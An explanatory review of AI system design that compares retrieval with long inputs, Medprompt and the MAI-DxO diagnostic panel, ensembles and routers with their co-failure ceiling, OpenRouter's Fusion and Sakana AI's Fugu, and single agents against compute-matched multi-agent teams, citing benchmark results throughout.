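Banerjee and colleagues tested five leading models on questions about 11 research papers, giving them either the full papers or only the three paragraphs a retriever ranked highest. The questions identified a paper only by an author's surname or a few words of its title. All five models scored higher with the full papers, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three paragraphs is not much text and there were only 38 answerable questions, but three open-weight models showed gaps of 0.07 to 0.24 on a larger set.

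These gaps nearly disappeared when Banerjee and colleagues included questions that the papers could not answer. The models with retrieval declined to answer 24–40% of the answerable questions, usually because the retriever had missed the right paragraph. They also tended to decline the unanswerable questions, where declining counted as correct. An overall score can therefore make a system with poor retrieval look as good as one given all the text.

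Banerjee and colleagues also measured how often the retriever found the facts needed to answer a question. Some questions about the news articles required two to four facts from different articles. The ten highest-ranked chunks contained at least one of the facts for 82% of these questions, but all of them for only 19%.

On the same questions, three models answered 78–86% correctly with long inputs and 44–60% with ten retrieved chunks. The comparison favored the long inputs, because they always contained the articles the question needed plus 20 others, while the retriever had to search all 609. The whole collection is about 1.2 million tokens, more than even GPT-5.5 can take, so a real system would still need to select articles.

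*When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025), a review, recommends long inputs when the evidence is spread evenly across several documents, and retrieval when a few relevant passages sit in a large collection. This advice fits these results fairly well. A company with three manuals can leave out the retriever if it can afford the tokens, but one with a million documents needs it.

A model given a long input must still find the right passage, and training can make it better at this. *LongR* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to consult the evidence in its input as it reasons. The trained model beat both simple retrieval and agents that search repeatedly on LongBench v2, a set of hard questions about long documents. Adding simple retrieval to the small model Qwen3-8B raised its score only from 32.99 to 34.59.

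### Browsing the web

If nobody has collected the documents in advance, the system has to search the web for them. OpenAI released the BrowseComp benchmark in 2025 to test this ability. Its 1,266 questions have answers that are hard to find but short and easy to check. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the benchmark's creators confirmed that ChatGPT, with or without browsing, could not solve the questions, and neither could an early version of Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for long web searches.

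OpenAI reported that GPT-4o answered 0.6% of the questions correctly without browsing and 1.9% with it. The finished version of Deep Research, which OpenAI had trained to browse, answered 51.5%. Adding a browser alone helped GPT-4o very little. These questions take many searches, and a model has to change its approach when one is failing. The reasoning model o1 answered 9.9% without a browser, so on this test longer reasoning helped more than GPT-4o's access to the web.

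The gap between GPT-4o and Deep Research has several causes. BrowseComp excludes questions that ChatGPT could answer when the benchmark was built, which pushed GPT-4o's score towards zero. Deep Research also ran on a newer reasoning model, and its training included tasks like those in BrowseComp. A same-model comparison would need the newer model's score with browsing but without that special training. The results do show that a tool that barely helps one model can be part of a very effective system with another.

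### Medprompt

Medical exam questions usually include everything the reader needs to know about the patient. They also require general medical knowledge, but GPT-4 had learned a great deal of it in training. A system can therefore improve the score mainly by getting the model to use its knowledge better.

In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested a procedure called Medprompt on MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

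1. In advance, GPT-4 writes a chain of thought for each question in a separate training set. The system discards any chain that ends in a wrong answer.
2. For each new question, a retriever finds the five most similar training questions and puts them in the prompt with their chains of thought.
3. GPT-4 answers the new question five times. The system shuffles the answer options each time, because models tend to favour certain positions.
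4. The system returns the most common answer.

GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five fixed examples and 90.2% with Medprompt. Med-PaLM 2, a Google model with extra medical training, had scored 86.5% using as many as 44 calls per question. When Nori and colleagues added Medprompt's parts one at a time, chains of thought added the most, 3.4 points. Putting examples in the prompt and voting over shuffled options added 2.2 points each. These gains might have been different if the parts had been added in another order, since they affect one another.

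GPT-4 scored higher with chains of thought it had written itself (86.9%) than with ones medical experts had written for Med-PaLM 2 (83.8%), using the same number of examples and no voting. The procedure also raised scores on exams outside medicine, in subjects such as law, accounting and electrical engineering, by an average of 7.3 points over a plain prompt.

Tuning a procedure on the same questions used to test it can inflate its score, so Nori and colleagues set aside a fifth of each medical dataset for a final test. Medprompt averaged 91.3% on those questions and 90.6% on the rest, so the gain does not seem to come from overfitting.

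### The same techniques with o1-preview

A year later, several of the same researchers tested whether OpenAI's first reasoning model still needed this help. In *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), Nori, Usuyama and colleagues report that o1-preview with a plain prompt scored 96.0% on MedQA, 5.8 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt, at lower cost.

The parts of Medprompt had very different effects on o1-preview. Adding five examples to the prompt significantly lowered its MedQA score, while a more detailed task description helped slightly. Voting over several answers with shuffled options still helped on every benchmark tested. This makes sense because o1-preview reasons step by step without examples, but its answers still vary.

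MedQA itself left little room for a system to improve the score. A score of 96% leaves only about 50 questions wrong, and some of the benchmark's questions have labelling errors or lack necessary information. The last few points were also expensive. Running the whole test using GPT-4o with examples cost about $5 and scored 88%. GPT-4o with Medprompt cost about $50 and scored 92%, while taking a vote across five o1-preview answers cost roughly $500 and scored about 96%.

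The researchers also used Japan's medical licensing exam from February 2024, which was too recent to be in o1-preview's training data.

| Model and prompt | Score on the Japanese exam |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, five examples | 87.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Medprompt | 92.7% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 92.7% |
| o1-preview, plain prompt | 98.2% |

Moving from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o raised scores on this exam as much as adding the full Medprompt system did. In most of these comparisons, the newer model on its own beat the older model with its system. One exception was a set of clinical knowledge questions, on which GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt scored 95.8% and o1-preview scored 93.6%.

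### A panel of doctors played by one model

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that is closer to a doctor's work, since real patients don't arrive with a list of all the relevant findings. It uses 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The model starts with a description of two or three sentences and can then ask questions, order medical tests or commit to a diagnosis. Another model has the full case file and provides a finding only on request. If the model being tested orders a medical test that the published case does not mention, it receives an invented but plausible result, because a missing result would reveal that the test was irrelevant.

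Microsoft's system for this task, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors with different jobs. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests when a cheaper one would do, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. The panel then debates and agrees on the next action. In the "ensemble" version, several panels work on the case separately and a final panel chooses among their diagnoses.

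| System | Correct diagnoses | Medical cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, plain prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, limited budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The costs are for tests and doctor's visits. Running the model cost only about 15 cents a case, so the extra computation hardly matters here, unlike in most of the programming and mathematics comparisons.

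With a plain prompt, o3 could already ask questions and order tests, so the table measures the value of the panel, not access to information. For o3, a single panel's gain in accuracy was about ten cases out of 304, which was not statistically significant, though the ensemble's gain was. The saving in medical costs was much clearer, at about 70% for the version with a limited budget, with no loss of accuracy.

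One case shows how the panel saved money. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. With a plain prompt, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitizer, and confirmed the diagnosis with a targeted test, at a total cost of $795.

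Weaker models gained more accuracy. Across models from several companies, MAI-DxO added an average of 11 points, and the gains from a single panel were significant for every model except o3 and o4-mini. However, the plain prompt was very short and gave no advice about costs or questioning a first impression, so some of the improvement may come from better instructions, which a single call could also include.

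### Newer medical results

Microsoft published an updated study of MAI-DxO in *Science* in October 2026. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of the complex journal cases, compared with 36% for general practitioners and general internists who could consult reference materials, according to the Chinese news report *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (IT之家, 2026). It scored 80% on a separate set of emergency department cases, according to *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026). Both tests were simulations, and Microsoft plans a hospital study.

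The system performed best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. IT之家 reports that, in the study's data, much of the improvement in diagnosis came from stronger underlying models, and the panel increased it further. This fits the 2025 results, in which switching from GPT-4o to o3 added 29 points and giving o3 a panel added three.

The comparison with doctors is little evidence of whether the panel is necessary. In another *Science* study, from April 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on real emergency cases (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing*, 2026).

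Other teams have found larger gains from systems of this kind. In *MeDxAgent* (2026), a system of four cooperating agents, all running on GPT-4o, diagnosed 57.4% of cases correctly, compared with 47.1% for the baseline. Less than half of that gain came from the agents, because a better way of questioning the patient had already raised the score to 52.8%. The same design improved the results of two newer models, Grok-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, without changes to its prompts.

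*MDIA* (2026) reports a large gain with a more recent model on OpenAI's HealthBench Professional benchmark. A multi-agent system running on Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.617 on 525 cases, compared with 0.438 for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone and 0.481 for GPT-5.4, the best bare model in the comparison. An earlier single-agent version of the system scored 0.578, so most of the improvement probably came from the tools and instructions around the model rather than from using several agents. The developers measured their system's scores themselves but took the bare models' scores from OpenAI's paper, so differences in setup could account for part of the 0.18 gap between the system and Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, though probably not all of it.

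## Does a team of different models beat the best single model?

A team of different models can beat its best member, but picking one member's answer for each question seldom gains much in practice. Larger gains come from having a model read several answers and write a new one. However, much of that gain can appear even when all the answers come from the same model.

Mixing models may help because repeated calls to one model tend to repeat its mistakes. A model from another company was trained differently, so it may have learned something the first one didn't.

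### Four ways to combine models

Routers and cascades both select which model should answer, but only a cascade runs a cheap model first. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou introduced FrugalGPT, an early cascade of language models, in 2023.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) built a cascade from GPT-5-nano and the much more expensive Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5-nano answered each question five times, and the system called Opus when those answers disagreed too much. GPT-5-nano was right on 74.8% of the questions and Opus on 92.1%. To reach 85%, a system that chose questions for Opus at random would have to send it 59% of them. A system that could identify exactly which questions GPT-5-nano got wrong would need to send only 11%, assuming Opus did as well on those questions as on the others.

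Agreement among five answers is not a very good signal, but the cascade still beat random assignment by about 11 points at the same budget. The advantage nearly disappeared when Chen added noise to the signal. This kind of cascade is mainly a way to save money, because it is meant to approach the strong model's accuracy without paying for that model on every question.

In a majority vote among different models, weak members can outvote a strong one, a problem that doesn't arise with repeated calls to one model. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, the vote scored 10 points below the group's best member on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and 2 points below on a mix of easier benchmarks.

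The remaining method is synthesis, in which a model reads all the answers and writes a new one. Mixture-of-Agents, from Junlin Wang and colleagues (2024), does this in layers. Several models answer, the next layer of models reads those answers and writes improved ones, and a final model combines the results.

In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that merging several answers from the best model alone, a method they call Self-MoA, often beat merging answers from different models. Different models make more varied mistakes, but if some of them are weaker, the mixture also makes more mistakes. Mixing should therefore help only if the models are about equally good.

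Chen found that, among six models that scored between 74% and 86.5% on MMLU-Pro, combining answers from three different models beat combining three answers from the best one by 2.7 points on average. The mixture won in all 60 random splits of the data. On MATH-500 its advantage was 2.0 points, which could be due to chance.

### The co-failure ceiling

Routers, cascades and votes all return an answer that some member of the pool gave, which limits how well they can do. Suppose each model in a pool answers every question once, and let β be the share of questions that all of them get wrong. This is the co-failure rate. On those questions every available answer is wrong, so any method that returns one of them is wrong too. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed

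1 − β

A perfect selector, which picks a right answer whenever any model gives one, would have accuracy 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. If the best single model has accuracy a, selection can add at most (1 − β) − a, the share of questions that the best model misses but some other model gets right.

The ceiling is coverage measured across different models instead of repeated samples. It applies to one set of answers, so running the models again could raise it.

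Chen shows that the correlations between each pair of models' errors don't determine β once a pool has three or more models. Developers often judge a pool by these correlations, assuming that if they are low, some models will be right where others are wrong. The table gives an example with three models, X, Y and Z, and four questions.

| Question | Models that are wrong in pool A | Models that are wrong in pool B |
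|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | X, Y and Z |
| 2 | Y and Z | X |
| 3 | X and Z | Y |
| 4 | X and Y | Z |

In both pools, each model is wrong on two questions, and any two models are wrong together on one. Independent errors would overlap just as often, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But β is 0 in pool A and 25% in pool B, so a perfect router would score 100% in pool A and 75% in pool B.

If each question has only two possible answers, a majority vote has the opposite result, scoring 25% in pool A, where the one right model is usually outnumbered, and 75% in pool B. So a developer can't tell from the correlations whether to build a router or hold a vote, or whether either would help.

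Adding models lowers β only until the remaining failures are on questions that defeat all of them. Suppose 5% of questions are too hard for every model, and on the rest each model independently fails 20% of the time. With m models,

β = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^m

Two models give a co-failure rate of 8.8%, and five bring it down to 5.03%. Another sixty would make almost no difference.

### What 67 models missed

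Chen measured co-failure in a pool of 67 models from 21 developers, ranging from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small open-weight models. Some benchmarks used only part of the pool.

| Benchmark | Models | Questions all models missed | Best single model | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 5.2% (17 of 330) | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Programming contests | 18 | 7.9% (5 of 63) | 82.5% | 92.1% |
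| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 0% (0 of 130) | 84.6% | 100% |

The counts are small, especially for programming, where the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.6% to 17.6%. The pool also excluded versions of models built for long reasoning, which would probably have missed fewer of the mathematics problems. But on MATH-500, pairwise correlations were a misleading guide to how often all 67 models would fail together. A standard statistical model fitted to them predicted that this would happen on 2.1% of the problems, less than half the actual rate.

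The GPQA ceiling of 100% overstates what a selector could achieve. If 52 models guess among four options, at least one will almost certainly be right, but a selector has no good way to recognise a lucky guess. Chen removed the options and had 18 models answer in their own words. All 18 failed the same 10 of the 79 questions that every model completed (12.7%). A panel of five language models graded the answers, and the share of questions that every model failed ranged from 3.8% under the most lenient marking rule to 24.1% under the strictest.

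On all three benchmarks in the table, a perfect selector would score roughly 10 to 15 points higher than the best single model. Actual routers gained almost nothing in Chen's tests, which used 15 models and the easier mix of benchmarks. A simple learned router scored 90.6% on questions it hadn't trained on, compared with 90.1% for the best single model, a difference that could be chance. Two more sophisticated learned routers did worse than always using the best model. Chen also had GPT-5-mini choose a model for each question, given a summary of every model's strengths, and it chose the best overall model every time.

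Routing probably gains little because, when strong models disagree, it is hard to tell from a question's wording which one will get it right. A company with better information, such as records of which model had succeeded on similar customer requests, might build a more useful router. Chen did not train routers on the 67-model pool, so the evidence that routing gains little comes from the smaller pool.

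Using models from several developers also makes their errors only slightly less correlated. On the easier benchmarks, the average error correlation was 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different developers.

### Writing a new answer

Synthesis can exceed the ceiling because it can produce an answer that no member gave. Suppose a user asks two models when and where two countries signed a treaty. One gets only the year right, and the other gets only the city right. A selector would fail whichever answer it picked, but a model that reads both could combine the correct parts.

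Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) reports a case in which models were asked about the outcome of a battle in the computer game Heroes of Might & Magic III. Gemini 3.1 Pro used a wrong defence statistic, and GPT-5.5 misapplied one of the game's rules. In a second call, Gemini identified what each model had got right and produced the correct answer.

Synthesis removes the ceiling, but the synthesising model must still judge which parts are right, either from its own knowledge or by checking the reasoning. It can also replace a correct answer with an incorrect one.

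### Fusion

OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models, offers synthesis as a product called Fusion. It sends a request to a panel of models that can each search the web. A judge model compares their responses and lists points of agreement, contradictions, gaps and anything found in only one response. A model then uses that analysis to write the final answer.

Thomas (2026), in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion*, tested this on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks in fields such as law, medicine and finance. Each task has about 39 grading criteria, covering accuracy, depth, presentation and citations. Some criteria deduct points for errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every answer three times.

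A panel of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 66.0%, while GPT-5.5, the better of the two, scored 60.4% alone. With Gemini 3.1 Pro added, the panel scored 65.9%. Gemini had scored only 43.5% alone, so the lack of a gain fits the objection that weak members add little. Adding Gemini raised scores slightly in academic research and product comparison but lowered them in general knowledge and several other fields.

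In June, Thomas's *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion* reported new tests with Opus 4.8, including one of a panel made up only of Opus. Opus 4.8 also wrote the final answer for each of the panels below.

| System | DRACO score |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.0% |
| Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.8 | 65.5% |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 67.6% |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3% |

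Fusing Opus with itself added 6.7 points, and replacing one copy with GPT-5.5 added another 2.1. About three-quarters of the mixed pair's lead over Opus alone therefore didn't require a different model. The other 2.1 points may not all come from diversity, because GPT-5.5 was slightly better than Opus on this test. A panel of GPT-5.5 with itself would help separate the two explanations, but Thomas didn't report one.

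Two runs of one model can still differ usefully, because they may search for different things and find different sources. DRACO also favors synthesis, because it gives a report credit for each criterion it meets, so a report that combines the findings of two others can easily score higher than either. A panel also does more searching than a single model, so some of its gain comes from extra computation. Thomas suspected that Opus alone would have scored higher with more tool calls.

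The case for cheap panels weakened between the two posts. In May, a panel of Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 63.8%, about 22 points above its best member. In June, the same three models scored 64.7% with a much stronger model, Opus 4.8, writing the final answer. But DeepSeek alone had risen from 40.6% to 60.3%, which cut the panel's lead to about four points. Thomas called DeepSeek's score surprising but did not explain the rise.

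Another reason the June results are probably more reliable is that Thomas blocked the sites hosting DRACO's grading criteria before running the new tests. Thomas had discovered that the models' web searches were turning up those criteria.

TrustedRouter, a rival vendor, repeated the approach on the same tasks. Its post, *Surpassing Fable Frontier Performance with Fusion*, reports 70.6% for a panel of closed and open-weight models, again with Opus 4.8 writing the final answer. This supports the finding that panels do well on DRACO, although TrustedRouter also has a commercial interest in that result.

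### How Fugu learned to direct other models

Fusion follows the same steps for every request. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, instead trained language models to choose which other models to use. Its product, Fugu, launched in June 2026 in two versions, each of which looks to the user like a single model. At launch, they mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

The faster version, also called Fugu, builds on Trinity, an earlier Sakana system. Trinity's small coordinator chose a model at each turn and gave it the role of thinker, worker or verifier. Fugu drops the roles and only chooses the model. It reads the input, and a small added layer turns its internal state into a score for each model. Fugu makes this choice without writing any text, so it adds little delay. Sakana AI trained it in two stages.

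In the first stage, every worker attempted each of a large set of questions several times. Sakana AI converted their success rates into target probabilities, with worker j's target proportional to

exp(r_j / τ)

where r_j is that worker's success rate and τ controls how strongly the target favours the best worker. For example, with τ = 0.3, success rates of 90%, 60% and 30% become targets of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Training moved Fugu's choices towards these targets. The targets preserve how close the workers were, which a simple label for the best one would discard.

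The second stage used long tasks in programming tools such as Claude Code and Codex. A model that plans well may be poor at editing files or responding to errors, and scores on single questions don't show this. Sakana AI created many slightly altered copies of Fugu's trainable settings, tested each copy on the tasks, and combined the ones that completed the most. It repeated this over many generations.

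Fugu-Ultra, the slower version, builds on another Sakana system, the Conductor, and writes a plan of up to five steps in ordinary language. Each step specifies a subtask, the model that will do it, and which earlier results that model may read. A plan can have two models attempt a problem separately and a third compare their answers, or have one model write a program and another look for faults.

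Sakana AI trained Fugu-Ultra by reinforcement learning. A plan received a reward of 0 if the software couldn't read it, 0.5 if it was readable but led to a wrong answer, and 1 if it led to a right answer. Training compared each plan's reward with the average for several plans for the same question. If four plans scored 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the average was 0.5, so training made plans like the successful one more likely and plans like the unreadable one less likely. The workers' weights did not change.

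Agents in a plan can see one another's work only where the plan allows it. Without this restriction, the first agent's approach tended to shape what all the later ones did, which wasted the benefit of using different models.

In one Terminal Bench task, Fugu-Ultra assigned GPT-5.5 to build a server for software packages. GPT-5.5 reported that the server worked. Fugu-Ultra then had Opus look for risks, and Opus found that the test had reached a server left over from an earlier attempt. GPT-5.5 used Opus's findings to finish the task. The co-failure ceiling doesn't apply when models work together this way, because one model's work changes the problem given to the next.

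### Fugu against its own workers

Sakana AI compared both versions with the three main workers on 11 benchmarks. The table shows the highest score among those workers on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Best worker | Fugu | Fugu-Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 69.2 (Opus) | 59.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 78.2 (GPT) | 80.2 | 82.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 88.5 (Gemini) | 92.9 | 93.2 |
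| LiveCodeBench Pro (harder programming) | 88.4 (GPT) | 87.8 | 90.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 49.8 (Opus) | 47.2 | 50.0 |
| CharXiv Reasoning (scientific charts) | 84.2 (Opus) | 85.1 | 86.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 94.3 (Gemini) | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.9 (Gemini) | 60.1 | 58.7 |
| τ³ Banking (customer service) | 20.6 (Opus and GPT) | 21.7 | 20.6 |
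| Long Context Reasoning | 74.3 (GPT) | 74.7 | 73.3 |
| MRCRv2 (finding items in long texts) | 94.8 (GPT) | 86.6 | 93.6 |

Fugu-Ultra beat the best worker on seven benchmarks, tied on one and trailed on three. Its clearest gains, of 2.4 to 4.7 points, were in programming. Fugu also beat the best worker on seven benchmarks but scored far below it on two. On SWE-Bench Pro, Fugu scored about the same as GPT-5.5 and ten points below Opus, so it may have sent many of those tasks to the wrong worker.

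As a rough estimate, a user could get more than half of Fugu-Ultra's gain over the best single worker without an orchestrator, just by knowing in advance which worker is best at each benchmark. GPT-5.5, the best worker overall, averages 70.5 across the 11 benchmarks, and Fugu-Ultra averages 74.4. Using the best worker at each benchmark for all of its questions would average 72.8, which is also higher than Fugu's 71.9.

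Sakana AI took most of the workers' scores from their developers or from public leaderboards, so differences in harnesses and settings may account for some of the gaps. It also ran a few tests in which every system had the same setup. In one, each system ran 123 experiments to try to improve the training of a small language model. Fugu-Ultra finished with an average error of 0.9774, against 0.9781 for the best single model, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

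The result was more convincing in another test, where the systems wrote programs to recover the reading order of characters scattered across 25 pages of classical Japanese letters. Fugu-Ultra's program scored 0.776 out of 1, compared with 0.642 for the best single model's, although plain Fugu's scored only 0.473.

Sakana AI has since added newer models to the product's pool, after which its *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports gains of up to 7.9 points. According to the product page, *Sakana Fugu*, version 2.0 was best or joint best on five of eight benchmarks, though one of those five is the company's own internal benchmark.

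Outside tests of the launch version were informal and less favourable. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) collected early reactions. Ethan Mollick, an AI researcher, found Fugu-Ultra "incredibly slow", taking 30 minutes on his usual coding tests. He thought the results were fine but not as good as those of Anthropic's Fable 5. Another user thought its code for a 3D game was notably worse than GPT-5.5's. Several developers liked it for reviewing code and judged it about as good at this as Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

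One user had Fugu-Ultra and Opus 4.8 each build a copy of the game Crossy Road. Fugu-Ultra took 22 minutes and cost $7.32, while Opus took 79 minutes and cost $37.85, but the user preferred Opus's version.

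## How much of the gain is just more computation?

Extra computation often accounts for a large part of the gain. On tasks that consist of reasoning through a question, a team of model calls rarely beats a single call that is allowed as many thinking tokens as the whole team. Teams do better on tasks that split into separate parts and on tasks where a program can score every attempt. Many published comparisons don't show whether the gain came from the system's design or from extra computation, because the system used far more computation than the model it beat.

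If a system calls a model twenty times, its developers could have spent the same money on letting one model think for longer, taking a vote over twenty answers, or calling a more expensive model once. If one of these alternatives does as well, the system's design added nothing. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues called for evaluations that control for cost, because reporting accuracy alone encourages developers to build needlessly complex agents.

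### What counts as the same budget

Two systems can have equal budgets by one measure and very unequal budgets by another. Suppose a system must answer a question about a 10,000-token document. It could make a single call that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, or twenty parallel calls that each read the whole document and write 1,000 tokens. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the list price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol as $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. The table uses those prices and assumes that the model writes 100 tokens a second.

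| Measure | One long call | Twenty short calls |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1 | 20 |
| Tokens written | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Tokens read and written | 30,000 | 220,000 |
| Cost | $0.44 | $1.20 |
| Time to write | 200 seconds | 10 seconds |

The budgets match in tokens written, but the twenty calls cost almost three times as much and finish in a twentieth of the time. The provider's discount for re-reading the same text could bring the $1.20 below $0.60. Matching systems on tokens written would therefore produce a different experiment from matching them on cost, and a user waiting for an answer might care about speed instead.

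### One long chain of thought against a team

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and multi-agent teams the same budget of thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model writes while reasoning, not counting prompts and final answers. They tested four reasoning models on two sets of multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine several facts. A single call could use the whole budget, which a team's agents had to share.

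They tried five kinds of team. In the sequential one, a planner breaks the question into steps, a separate call handles each step and passes on its result, and a last call writes the answer. In debate, two calls answer separately and criticise each other's answers. A third design gives the question to four calls with different roles, including a fact extractor and a sceptic. The table shows average accuracy across the models and question sets.

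| Thinking tokens allowed | One call | Sequential team | Debate | Four roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 39.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

A budget of 100 tokens was too small for either the single call or the teams to reason usefully. With 1,000, the single call led every team by at least three points. By 10,000, the debate and four-role teams had almost caught up, mainly because the single call had stopped improving. So the experiment gives little reason to build a team for such questions, but it doesn't show that teams do much worse when tokens are plentiful.

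The budgets were upper limits, and the models often stopped before reaching them. On one set of questions with a limit of 1,000, the sequential team running on Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about twice as much reasoning as the single call and still scored lower. The team got 72 questions right that the single call got wrong, but the reverse happened on 124. The team also considered about twice as many people, places and other entities. This sometimes helped it find an answer that the single call had missed, but more often led it away from the question.

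### The data-processing argument

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single call to do at least as well. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single model can read, and M the messages that a team's members pass to whichever call writes the final answer. The members write those messages using C, so M depends on Y only through C. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, then gives

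I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C) is the amount of information that C carries about Y. Summarising or rewriting C can lose information about the answer but can't add any.

The lowest error rate achievable from C is also no higher than the lowest achievable from M. A model with access to C could write the same messages itself and then apply whatever rule the final call uses to get from M to an answer.

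This argument assumes that the single model uses its context perfectly. A real model may overlook the relevant line in a long input, and a team whose members each read a short extract might then do better. The argument also doesn't apply if team members bring in new evidence by searching the web or running code, because their messages then contain information that was not in C.

The inequality also ignores the work of reasoning, because it measures only information. A chain of thought is derived from the question, so by the same theorem it adds no information about the answer. Yet the single call's accuracy rose by almost 13 points when its limit went from 100 tokens to 1,000. If writing out intermediate steps can help one model this much, the theorem can't rule out that dividing the steps among several calls would help too, so the measured scores are better evidence than the theorem.

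Tran and Kiela tested the assumption about context by damaging the input to a small Qwen3 model. The single call still outperformed the sequential team when they replaced 30% of the input tokens with random ones, but the team was clearly better when they replaced 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is closer to what a poor retriever does, narrowed the single call's lead but didn't reverse it.

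### A planner and a critic

*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team on tasks that require many actions. In ALFWorld, an agent uses text commands to move around a simulated house and complete tasks such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. In the team, a planner set goals, an executor acted, and a critic commented when the executor got stuck. Every role ran on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B.

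An automatic procedure improved the prompts for the single agent and the team, using the same total number of model calls for each. The single agent then completed 75.4% of 134 new tasks, up from 65.7% with no added prompt, and the team completed 76.9%. The team's lead of two tasks could easily be chance (p = 0.80).

The paper describes this as a comparison at equal inference cost, but only the prompt search had equal budgets. In the final test, the team had no clear lead even though it used 1.8 times as many calls per task as the single agent (32.2 versus 18.0). The search had also left the planner's and critic's prompts empty, which suggests that it found nothing useful for them to do. When Dylan and colleagues instead allowed equal numbers of practice runs, which gave the team two to three times as many calls in the search, both sides completed 73.9% of tasks.

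The test was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The two sides differed on 16 tasks, and a rough calculation from those suggests that the team could be anywhere from about four points worse to about seven points better. A 7B model may also be too weak to plan or criticise well.

### Voting, debate and Mixture-of-Agents

In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) got results more favourable to teams. They compared methods at equal estimated running time, including the time a chip spends moving the model's weights out of memory. On 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, they gave Llama 3.1 70B up to about twenty times the computation of a single call.

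| Method | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| One call with a chain of thought | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency (majority vote over ten answers) | 68.7% |
| Debate among four agents | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-Agents, with layers of calls that merge earlier answers | 71.4% |

All the calls went to the same model, so none of the gain came from mixing models. Voting accounts for 4.4 of the 7.1 points between the top and bottom rows, and merging answers instead of counting them accounts for the other 2.7. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the advantage of merging over voting is uncertain. However, Wunderlich and colleagues saw similar patterns on a second benchmark and with a smaller model.

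With no more than three times the computation of a single call, voting was the best choice. Voting stopped improving at about ten answers, while Mixture-of-Agents kept gaining up to the largest size tested. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own answer used more computation than a single call but produced a lower score.

These results are compatible with Tran and Kiela's because the single model used its budget differently in the two studies. Llama 3.1 is not a reasoning model, so the alternative to a team was a vote among short answers. Tran and Kiela's models could use the same budget for one long chain of thought, in which a later step can correct an earlier one. Merging answers lets a model without reasoning training make similar corrections. Wunderlich and colleagues did not test reasoning models, so their study doesn't show that Mixture-of-Agents would beat a long chain of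 thought.

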